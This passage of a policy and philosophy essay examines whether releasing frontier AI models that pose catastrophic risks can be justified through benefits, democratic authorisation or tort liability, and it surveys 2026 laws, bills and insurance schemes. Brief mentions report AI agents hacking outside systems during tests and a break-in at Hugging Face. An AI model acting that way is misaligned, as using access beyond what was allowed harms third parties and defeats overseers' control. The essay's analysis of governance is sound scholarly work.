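Driving and flying also have settled rules about risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The same paper found that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 7% for setting such a limit, because the policy only implied one through thresholds for what its models could do. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but the threshold does not define how many deaths are acceptable or how probable they may be. *Open Problems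 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists tying acceptable risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem.

Finally, the harm a car crash can do is limited. It may kill several people, but insurers can usually pay the survivors, and officials can change the rules in response. An engineered epidemic could cost more than any insurer could pay, and after human extinction nobody would be left to change the rules.

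These differences apply only to AI's dangerous capabilities. A self-driving taxi is much more like an ordinary car than like a model that could help someone design a virus.

### When benefits to non-users justify the risk

Developers can accept all these differences and still have a good case for releasing a model, because some of its benefits, such as new drugs and better defences against hackers, reach people who never use it. Withholding such a model can therefore lead to deaths among non-users too.

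Aaronson's argument is strongest if AI makes everyone safer overall. Suppose other dangers have a 5% chance of ending civilisation this century, and AI would reduce that to 2% but add an independent 2% risk. The total risk would fall to about 4%, so blocking AI's release would leave everyone in greater danger. Non-users would face a new danger but still be safer overall, like the children who receive Frick's risky vaccine. On these figures, the release would pass the ex ante test, and it could also pass Hansson's test if the benefits were shared fairly.

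The figures are invented, however, and the argument works only if AI reduces the other dangers by more than it adds. Häggström says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. That seems reasonable when they profit from the release and other people bear much of the risk. Patients waiting for a cure could reply that delay also needs a justification. But extinction would eliminate all of the benefits, not just the year's worth lost to a one-year delay.

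The developer must also show that the benefits require the risk. Endörfer quotes Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. If vetted laboratories could develop the same drugs, giving everyone a model's most dangerous biological knowledge would be hard to justify. Small laboratories and hospitals may struggle to get approval if access is restricted. Even so, a developer who can identify specific benefits that cannot be achieved more safely has a much stronger case than one who merely hopes that a general release will do good.

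A release can therefore be permissible without non-users' consent. But somebody still has to choose a test, estimate the probabilities and decide how much risk is too much. Aaronson treats the Faust parameter as a matter of individual judgement, but people cannot each choose their own level of risk. Someone who would accept a 2% chance of extinction and a neighbour who would accept only one in a million face the same risk once a developer releases a model. If the developer decides alone, it decides for both of them, and whether it is entitled to do so remains an open question.

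## Can democratic authorization take the place of consent?

Suppose the surgeon's dangerous equipment is in the basement of a block of 40 flats, and the households vote 30 to 10 to let it stay. The neighbour who lives nearest votes against, so he has not consented. Most people would still think the vote makes a difference, because the surgeon is no longer deciding alone what everyone in the building must live with.

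Democratic authorization is permission for a risk from a political body that answers to the people exposed to that risk. An AI developer could perhaps justify imposing a risk better with this permission than by deciding alone. But the permission can help only if the people who lose the vote have a good reason to accept the result.

### Why a vote can bind the people who lose it

The equipment is either in the basement or it isn't, so the 40 households cannot each have their own way. If a single objector could forbid it, one household would decide for the other 39, and if the surgeon could install it regardless, the surgeon would decide for all 40. Somebody has to lose, but a vote gives every household an equal say, so the losers can accept the result without accepting that anyone else counts for more than they do. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model that could help someone start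 an epidemic.

Democratic authorization gives people only a share in a decision, which is much less than a patient's veto, but it also leaves them more grounds for complaint. A patient who accepts the risk of infection waives any complaint about being exposed to it. The outvoted neighbour has made no such waiver, so he can still insist that the surgeon maintain the equipment and claim damages if it explodes.

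Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, treats authorization as similar to consent but given collectively, since both can make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. He starts from the idea that people under someone else's power are not that person's equals and do not control their shared life. They regain equality and control if they granted the power themselves and can take it back, but not merely because the power is used wisely.

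It seems reasonable to extend Lazar's authorisation requirement to the release of models that pose grave risks to non-users, though not small ones, because he relaxes the requirement when little is at stake. A developer could object that Lazar is writing about governing, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution, and that releasing a model gives non-users no orders. But his objections to power do not depend on orders, since he counts exposure to the risk of wrongful interference as a loss of freedom. He does allow that a good enough purpose can justify unauthorised power where no less objectionable means would work. That might excuse a developer that released a model early to help stop an epidemic already under way, but not one that had months to seek authorisation.

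### What authorization requires

People who lose a vote have no reason to accept the result if they had no real say in the decision, which can happen in several ways.

Electing a government does not, by itself, authorize a particular AI risk. Someone has to decide about that risk, including how much of it is acceptable. A legislature need not vote on every model, since Lazar thinks officials can often justify a system of decisions instead of each decision. It could set a rule for a class of models, as it does for aircraft. But a law that forbids "unacceptable" risks leaves the decision to whoever defines the word. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, found such choices throughout the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, including which harms counted, how to add them up and what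 level to accept. Under the proposal, most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance. Orwat and colleagues were concerned with rights such as privacy and dignity, which are harder to measure than deaths, but deciding how many deaths are acceptable is also a value judgement.

The public also needs information to authorize power. Lazar compares authorizing secret power to consenting without knowing what you are consenting to. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of it. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. The constable cannot show you that they have any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer it. He requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to work out whether the people in power have a right to it and are using it properly, but not that citizens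 understand every technical detail.

Permission means little if the body giving it could not have refused. If a parliament can question a developer but not block a release, its approval adds nothing, just as a patient's "yes" adds nothing if the surgeon would have operated anyway.

Everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, a requirement political theorists call the all-affected principle. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle, taken strictly, gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, since nobody knows whom a decision will affect until they know what the options are. Limiting the principle to people who face a serious risk makes it more manageable for a factory or a dam, but does not help much with an engineered epidemic, which could reach any country.

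Finally, the public must be able to change its mind. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A legislature that permits a downloadable model therefore gives up its power to revoke the permission, so it has good reason to ask for stronger evidence first.

### Who should judge a catastrophic risk

Expertise is not enough to make these decisions, though some people would leave them to experts because most voters know little about virology or machine learning. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) shows why by examining the study of existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of such risks covers a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as well as extinction. On that definition, a peaceful and sustainable world that stopped developing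 new technology for good would have suffered an existential catastrophe. An expert who accepts this may count a long ban on AI as a disaster in itself. Someone who would be happy to live in that world disagrees, and data cannot settle their disagreement.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential ideas come from an unrepresentative and powerful minority. They accept that this does not make the ideas wrong, but think relying on them alone is risky. They recommend studying what the public believes and using deliberative democratic processes. They also warn that people can misuse the fear of catastrophe to justify dangerous emergency measures, so a government's claim to be preventing catastrophe also needs scrutiny.

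A natural division of labour is for experts to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and for the public to decide how much risk to accept. Scott Aaronson's 2%, for example, is the risk of catastrophe he would accept, and his knowledge of computer science gives it no special weight. But voters also have to decide which experts to believe when estimates differ by a factor of thousands, so they need institutions that make experts defend their figures against each other in public.

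### The law in December 2026

Governments have responded to dangerous capabilities in three main ways. They have recorded risks by making developers describe them, limited risks by setting conditions or stopping a model, and permitted risks by examining a model and approving its release.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. California's law, in effect since January 2026, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But it leaves large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York began registering developers in November. Companies with over $500 million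 in annual revenue must register by January 1, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

These laws mainly require developers to report the risk, though they also limit it slightly by holding developers to their own published promises. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument for beginning with reports, but a legislature can require a report on a danger without accepting the danger.

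The European Union's law goes further. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). These powers limit the risk, and they have a clear democratic basis, since an elected parliament and the member states' governments adopted the law. But a developer can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval, and the law sets no acceptable probability of catastrophe. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their agents had hacked outside systems. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover the tests in which this happened, because it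 exempts research.

The United States government has come closest to approving individual models, although it officially denies doing so. A June 2 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, which lasts 30 days according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The order said its section on these models did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) treats this as a warning to the whole industry. On June 26, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given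 the "green light" for a broad launch.

Anthropic regained permission on June 30. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the company had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

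These reviews fail Lazar's publicity test almost as badly as the secret litter constables do. Someone could still defend them as democratic, since the president is elected and can refuse a release, and they may have made non-users safer. But the administration finalised its framework in August without publishing it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explained that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it. The Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, notes that Congress never explicitly gave the president the power to refuse a release, and warns that he could favour a company in which his family had invested. The think tank is a critic of the administration and does not claim that this has happened, but citizens who cannot see the framework cannot rule it out.

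In September the White House turned to promises from the industry. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The executive order Trump signed that day told the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, but added no safety duties. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

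The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord at most records the risk. Keeping these promises may make the companies safer, but they would still make the decisions themselves.

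The table applies the conditions for authorization to these arrangements. It leaves out reach, because none of the arrangements gives a vote to people outside its own territory.

| Arrangement | Effect on the risk | Decision on this risk | Open to public checking | Power to refuse | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Mainly records it | No | Partly | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Limits it | Partly | Partly | Within the EU | Within the EU |
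| White House reviews | Permit it in practice | Yes, at least for hacking | No | Yes, in practice | Yes, for models on the developer's servers |
| September accord | Records it at most | No | Barely | No | No |

### Bills that would govern release

Congress could give the power to block models a firmer legal basis. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge a refusal in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would limit the risk, but it would also override state AI laws. By the end of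 September the talks had stalled, and the senators expected no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress may reasonably want one national rule, but if it removes the states' powers without creating equivalent federal powers, fewer public bodies can refuse a risk. The draft has not become law, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now has a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

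*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two more proposals joined Trahan's in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would permit the risk in the full sense, by requiring approval before each advanced model's release. FRONTIER would limit the risk without setting binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used even internally. This testing would cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before any release. It could also limit how fast a developer's models improve.

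None of the three bills has passed. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January unless lawmakers act within weeks.

### Polls, ballots and citizens' assemblies

Without a law, developers and their critics both appeal to public opinion. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This makes it hard to claim that Americans would approve of the current pace if asked. But the respondents did not weigh a particular model's dangers against its benefits, and no developer had to slow down because of their answers, so the poll would not have authorised a release even if most respondents had approved of the pace.

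Local votes on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, gave people real power to refuse them. On November 3, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which used CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water and air pollution. Blocking a data centre can spare a town those burdens, but it cannot protect the town from an epidemic that someone plans with a model running in another state. The votes therefore do not settle whether anyone may release the model.

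Citizens' assemblies address a different weakness of polls. A randomly chosen group hears evidence, questions experts and discusses the options before making recommendations. An assembly could spend several weekends discussing what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable, which few voters will ever do. Critics object that assemblies lack power, and the record partly supports them. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member Citizens' Convention for Climate unfiltered, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. In Ireland, an assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The referendum authorised the change, which the assembly had helped voters to understand. An assembly on AI would similarly need a legislature or electorate committed to voting on its recommendations.

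### Whether a legislature's silence is permission

Developers can argue that legislatures know about AI and have mostly left it legal to release a model. In a free country people may do what the law does not forbid, and requiring a vote on every new business would be intolerable. This argument shows that a release is lawful, but an act can be lawful without any public body ever having considered it.

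Legislative silence can also have many causes. Everett and Gold report that Senator Ted Cruz, who helped negotiate the stalled Senate draft, said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement. The senators had failed to agree on how to control the risk, which is different from agreeing to accept it. If they had studied the evidence and then voted down a power to block models, developers would have a better claim to authorization. Even then, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would question what the senators knew. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, it and other organisations complained that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what the models could do.

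### Majorities that endanger minorities

A majority can authorize a risk that falls mainly on other people. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site to study for the country's nuclear waste. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, as federal law allowed, and both houses of Congress overrode him. The decision had democratic authorization by ordinary standards, but Nevadans could still complain that the other 49 states had voted to send them a danger those states did not want.

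Democratic authorization settles who may decide, so it cannot by itself make an unfair decision permissible. Rights that a simple majority cannot remove, compensation, and a duty to consider safer alternatives can protect people who lose out. So can the power to revoke a decision. For example, Nevada's politicians kept fighting the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste project, and the federal government stopped funding it before any waste arrived.

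Voters who approve a model that could cause an epidemic would at least be endangering themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful that the other 49 states lacked. But old people, people with weak immune systems and people who live far from a hospital would be more likely to die, while the healthy and wealthy might gain more from the model.

### Foreigners and future people

The United States has about 4% of the world's population and the European Union about 6%. Even if both held ideal votes on a model, roughly nine in ten of the people exposed to a global epidemic would have had no say. A foreign government could ban the model at home, but the ban would not protect its people from an attacker elsewhere. That government may also be unable to examine the model. Conner lists as an open question whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

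The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a partial remedy, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain will seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Disclosure and outside checks would help governments whose citizens are exposed to models built abroad. But even if countries agreed to these principles, the compact would not let one country refuse a risk that another had approved. A treaty could require several countries to approve the most dangerous models, though this would bring back the veto problem among governments. Many of those governments also do not answer to their own people, so their approval would not be democratic.

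Future people cannot vote on decisions made today. Some places have created an office to speak for them, such as the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales, but nobody can check whether it does so accurately. Present voters can do more for them by avoiding decisions that later voters could not reverse. This favours models that a developer can withdraw, and counts strongly against any release with a real chance of causing extinction.

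### Test results too dangerous to publish

Voters cannot safely see everything they would need to judge a model. A report that explained exactly how a model helped to design a virus would also help attackers. The June order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' hacking abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Some secrecy there is sensible, partly because developers who had seen the test questions could train a model on them, which would make its results worthless as a measure of what it can do.

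But the government can meet Lazar's standard without publishing dangerous details. Citizens can judge whether officials are using their power properly if they know what kinds of harm the tests cover, what result leads to a refusal, who makes the decision and how often that person overrules the testers. The government could publish all of this without revealing any step of an attack. The danger of publishing some test results therefore does not justify keeping the whole White House framework secret.

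Voters can delegate the review of the remaining secrets. Legislators with security clearance could read the full results, and inspectors could test the models, as SAFE's evaluators would. The legislators would get their authority from an election, and voters could remove them.

A 2013 exchange exposed a weakness in delegation. At a public hearing, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said that it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents three months later. In addition to access, cleared legislators therefore need either the power to stop a release without explaining every reason in public or a lawful way to tell voters that they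 disagree with the government's account.

### The cost of delay

Waiting for permission can lead to deaths. If a model would save 1,000 lives a year through better medical research, a 30-day review would result in about 82 more deaths. Suppose the model also carried the one-in-a-million risk of extinction in Häggström's example, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The review would then need to reduce that risk by about 1% to offset the deaths from the delay. A review that changed nothing would result in those 82 deaths without improving safety, so regulators should review only the models that might be dangerous.

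The interventions of 2026 were fairly short. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the reported approval for a broad launch. The officials involved were working without public rules, and a process with published reasons and a right of appeal would probably take longer. But most of that delay wouldn't have to be repeated for every model. Once a legislature has decided what risks are acceptable and which tests a model must pass, a regulator can apply the same rules to each release.

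Passing the law takes longer. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it was enacted, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The bill would partly address this by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. A legislature could limit such powers to a few months and let courts review each order. Officials could then act before the full rules were ready, without keeping that discretion indefinitely.

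## Can liability take the place of consent?

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, could protect non-users of AI, since victims can go to court without waiting for a legislature to act. If the surgeon's equipment explodes and injures the neighbour, the neighbour can sue for his medical bills and lost wages, even though he never signed anything and no public body ever considered the equipment.

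In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor, explains why he favours liability. When OpenAI sells a product, the price leaves out the harm the product might do to a third person. If the company had to pay for that harm, it would have a reason to take every precaution worth its cost. The government wouldn't need to know what those precautions were. Weil thinks developers are better placed to find them, though he says even the leading ones don't really know how to build safe systems. People also wouldn't have to agree on the odds of a disaster before a release. A developer that believed its model was harmless could release it, and pay if it was wrong.

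### Deterrence and legitimacy

Someone who defends liability may be claiming that it deters harm by making developers more careful, or that a developer that is ready to pay for harm is entitled to impose the risk. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A thief who always had to pay for what he took would probably steal less, but being ready to pay would not give him a right to steal.

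Governments sometimes take property without consent and pay for it, as when they buy up houses to build a road. The owners get a fair price but cannot refuse. A supermarket chain that wanted the same land could not demolish the houses without the owners' consent, even if it compensated them. Payment makes the government's action fairer to the owners, but the government has the authority to act because it is a public body with a public purpose.

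### Crossing a boundary and paying afterwards

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with that person's consent. He asks whether they may also cross it without consent if they afterwards pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed it.

Nozick's main objection to allowing harm with compensation is that people would live in fear. Someone who broke an arm and received $2,000 might be content with the bargain. But if a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid. The stranger could pay his victims extra for their fear, but if the law allowed paid assaults, people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and they would get nothing. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit acts that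 people fear even when they expect full compensation. This argument does not apply to every act done without consent, since he would not be afraid if someone might take his car and pay him in full for it.

He also objects to the price. Suppose the surgeon would pay up to $1,000 to keep some equipment against the neighbour's wall, and the neighbour would accept anything above $300. If they bargained, they would settle on a price between the two. Under a rule of full compensation, the neighbour gets only $300 and the surgeon keeps the whole $700 gain, even though the neighbour never agreed to the deal.

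Nozick still allows some crossings without consent, because finding the victims and asking them can be impossible or extremely expensive. A developer could argue that this describes AI, since nobody knows in advance who would die in an epidemic. But people fear epidemics, and would go on fearing them even if someone promised to compensate them. The developer might reply that one release adds too little risk to frighten anyone. Nozick recognizes that many acts that are harmless enough individually can add up to a frightening total, and then somebody has to choose which ones to allow. Although he defends a minimal state, he admits that requiring the benefits to be "great enough" helps little without a social mechanism for deciding when they are.

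However, fear is a weak basis for the argument. Nozick wonders whether people who grew up amid random attacks would stop fearing them. Similarly, people who were used to AI risks, or had never heard of them, would have no complaint based on fear. But someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man still seems to wrong him, even though the man feels no fear.

### Whether payment can right a wrong

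A thief who replaces the bicycle he stole from you makes up for your loss but not for the wrong of stealing it. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* (2019), argues that compensation can also repair the wrong if it expresses real regret. She compares a student dining club that wrecked restaurants year after year, paying generously for the damage, with a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers its owner a whole collection of seashells. The club plainly intends to do it again, whereas the child's offer shows regret even though the seashells cover almost none of the cost.

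A developer cannot offer this kind of compensation in advance. A promise to pay for any harm, made before a release, does not express regret, because the developer is about to go ahead with the release. Hayenhjelm concludes that such a promise does not justify imposing a risk. It may persuade people to consent, or share the burden more fairly if they already have. For example, everyone might agree to a nuclear plant, and the people living next to it might receive something extra. She cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who objected that Nozick's scheme turns compensation into a price for pursuing one's own ends.

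Despite that objection, a promise to pay may still be one of several things required for a risk to be permissible. Drivers carry insurance before they have hurt anyone, and most people would think worse of them if they didn't.

Endörfer gives a reason to think liability can take the place of consent, using the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer injured by falling aircraft debris. Suppose the airlines can either pay $500,000 to anyone who is hit or pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents now and nothing later. Each person's chance of injury is one in a million, so the two offers have the same expected value. Ex ante contractualists, who look only at people's prospects beforehand, have no reason to prefer compensating the injured, and they would have to favour the upfront payment if the airlines raised it to a dollar. Jeb would then lose his arm and receive a dollar, which Endörfer calls callous.

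Ex post contractualists can insist on the $500,000, because without it Jeb's injury would outweigh the passengers' interest in flying. Their opponents could reply that people should help Jeb anyway, simply because he is badly hurt. Endörfer responds that if this help is worth about $500,000, the ex post view permits flying too and is no longer too strict. If the help only covers the trip to hospital, it leaves Jeb far worse off than he needs to be.

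This supports making developers pay for harms such as stolen data or damaged computers. But Endörfer also argues that compensation can't justify every risk. Aiming a revolver with five loaded chambers at people's legs and pulling the trigger would be unacceptable even if the shooter paid for the injuries. If compensation is ruinously expensive, the people who must pay it may also have grounds to reject the arrangement.

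### Negligence and strict liability

What a victim can recover depends on the rule the court applies. Under negligence, people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care, so the neighbour would have to show that the surgeon had skipped some reasonable precaution, such as an inspection. Under strict liability, people pay even if they were careful, so he would only have to show that the equipment caused his injury.

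Non-users would often struggle to prove negligence against an AI developer. The developer would hold most of the evidence, and it is hard to say what a careful developer would have done if nobody knows how to make the model safe.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon activities that can create large risks to others even when people are careful. If a pet tiger injures someone, its owner has to pay, however strong the cage was.

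Training the most capable AI models is still uncommon, even though many people use AI, because only a few companies do it. Likewise, many people live in buildings whose foundations required blasting, but very few of them have ever handled dynamite. The comparison is much weaker for a small model that sorts photographs. Weil would have a judge decide whether each company's part in an accident was abnormally dangerous. If one company trained a model, another adapted it and a third sold it, some might be strictly liable and the others liable only if negligent.

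The choice of liability rule also affects whether a developer releases a model. Under negligence, a developer that has taken all reasonable care owes nothing, so it can ignore the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for harm that occurs despite that care, which gives it a reason to wait six months if better safety tools are on the way.

### When the damages are too large to pay

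Both rules are much less effective against a defendant who cannot pay, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. For the same reason, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

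Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Under strict liability:

Expected harm = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Expected payment = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

For $2 billion, the developer can buy a safeguard that would halve the chance of disaster. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $0.5 billion, so a developer that cares only about money will not buy it. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $400 billion. The developer will also release the model if it expects to earn more than $1 billion from it, even though the expected harm is $10 billion. Shavell (2005) describes how people with too few assets take too little care and take up harmful activities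 too often.

Negligence can work better than strict liability in such cases, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability. If the safeguard cost $0.8 billion, the developer still wouldn't buy it under strict liability, where it would save only $0.5 billion. But if courts treated leaving it out as negligent, the developer would buy it, because doing so would save the full $1 billion. If it cost $2 billion, the developer wouldn't buy it under either rule. Under negligence, though, victims would get nothing if the developer bought the safeguard and the disaster happened anyway.

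### Weil's punitive damages

A developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay for a smaller accident. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done, when an accident could easily have been much worse. The developer would in effect pay for the disaster it risked but did not cause.

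In the example above, the developer could never pay for $9 billion of the expected harm. Suppose the model also has a 30% chance of causing a near miss, a smaller accident of the same kind. If a court would award $30 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer's expected payment rises by 0.3 × $30 billion, or $9 billion, which covers the shortfall. A safeguard that halves the chance of both accidents now saves the developer $5 billion in expected payments, so the developer will buy the safeguard.

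The proposal depends on near misses being fairly likely. If the chance of one were 5%, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the developer has. In this example, the method fails once the chance falls below 9%. Weil accepts that his framework wouldn't work very well if developers expected near misses to be rare.

A developer might also stop every near miss without preventing the catastrophe. A filter that did this would save the developer $9 billion in expected damages and leave the public in nearly as much danger. A comment in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this problem and suggests concentrating the damages on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is the right aim, but a court would have to identify those accidents before any catastrophe had happened.

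American law would have to change as well. Weil says courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those awards can exceed the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. A $30 billion award for a near miss that did $100 million of damage would be 300 times the compensation.

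Punitive damages also bring back the dispute over probabilities, which liability was supposed to avoid. Each side would call experts to say how close the accident had come to a catastrophe, and a jury would have to settle on a figure. Weil replies that juries only need to be roughly right on average. That might be enough with hundreds of cases, but there may be very few.

The money would go to the people hurt in the near miss, and everyone else the model had endangered would get nothing. This does not weaken the deterrent, but it matters if payment is supposed to justify exposing the people who get nothing to the risk.

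### Insurance and pooled funds

Weil now combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a version in which developers would have to carry more insurance if their models had more dangerous capabilities.

Few developers would buy full cover voluntarily. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $10 billion, and $9 billion of that would pay for damages the developer could never have paid itself. If the law required the policy, the developer would have to take the whole expected harm into account. An insurer that could check for the safeguard would lower the premium to $5 billion once the developer installed it, and the developer would save $3 billion after paying for the safeguard.

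Compulsory insurance might make things worse if the insurer could not verify the safeguard, because the premium would be the same with or without it and the developer would no longer be risking its own $100 billion. Shavell notes that insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. An insurer could confirm that an AI developer had a monitoring tool, but would find it harder to tell how the staff responded to its alerts.

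Nobody sells a policy this large anyway. Weil said in 2024 that the largest liability policies covered around $10 billion, which is 1% of the harm in the example. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths at the value US regulators use, roughly $10 million per life.

A legislature could instead allow only companies worth at least $1 trillion to release such models. Shavell objects that a rule like this excludes companies that could easily pay for the expected harm, though not for the worst case. It would also concentrate the technology in a few giant firms.

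Developers could compensate more victims by pooling their money. Suppose ten companies, each worth $100 billion and each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, agree that all of them will pay up to $100 billion if any one of them causes it. They could then pay the victims of the first disaster in full, but would have nothing left for a second. A company that installed the safeguard would still save itself only $0.5 billion, but it would save the other nine a total of $4.5 billion. The companies would therefore have a strong reason to police each other, and they could refuse to admit any company that would not install the safeguard.

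The table shows what the developer can expect to pay under each arrangement, leaving out the $2 billion price of the safeguard.

| Arrangement | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Negligence, if courts require the safeguard | $1 billion | Nothing | No |
| Punitive damages, with a 30% chance of a near miss | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
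| Full insurance, if the insurer can check | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Full insurance, if the insurer cannot check | $10 billion | $10 billion | No |
| Pool of ten companies | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | Only if the others insist |

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has used insurance and a pool for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Electricity companies had been reluctant to build reactors because a serious accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million. The Act added $500 million of government money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

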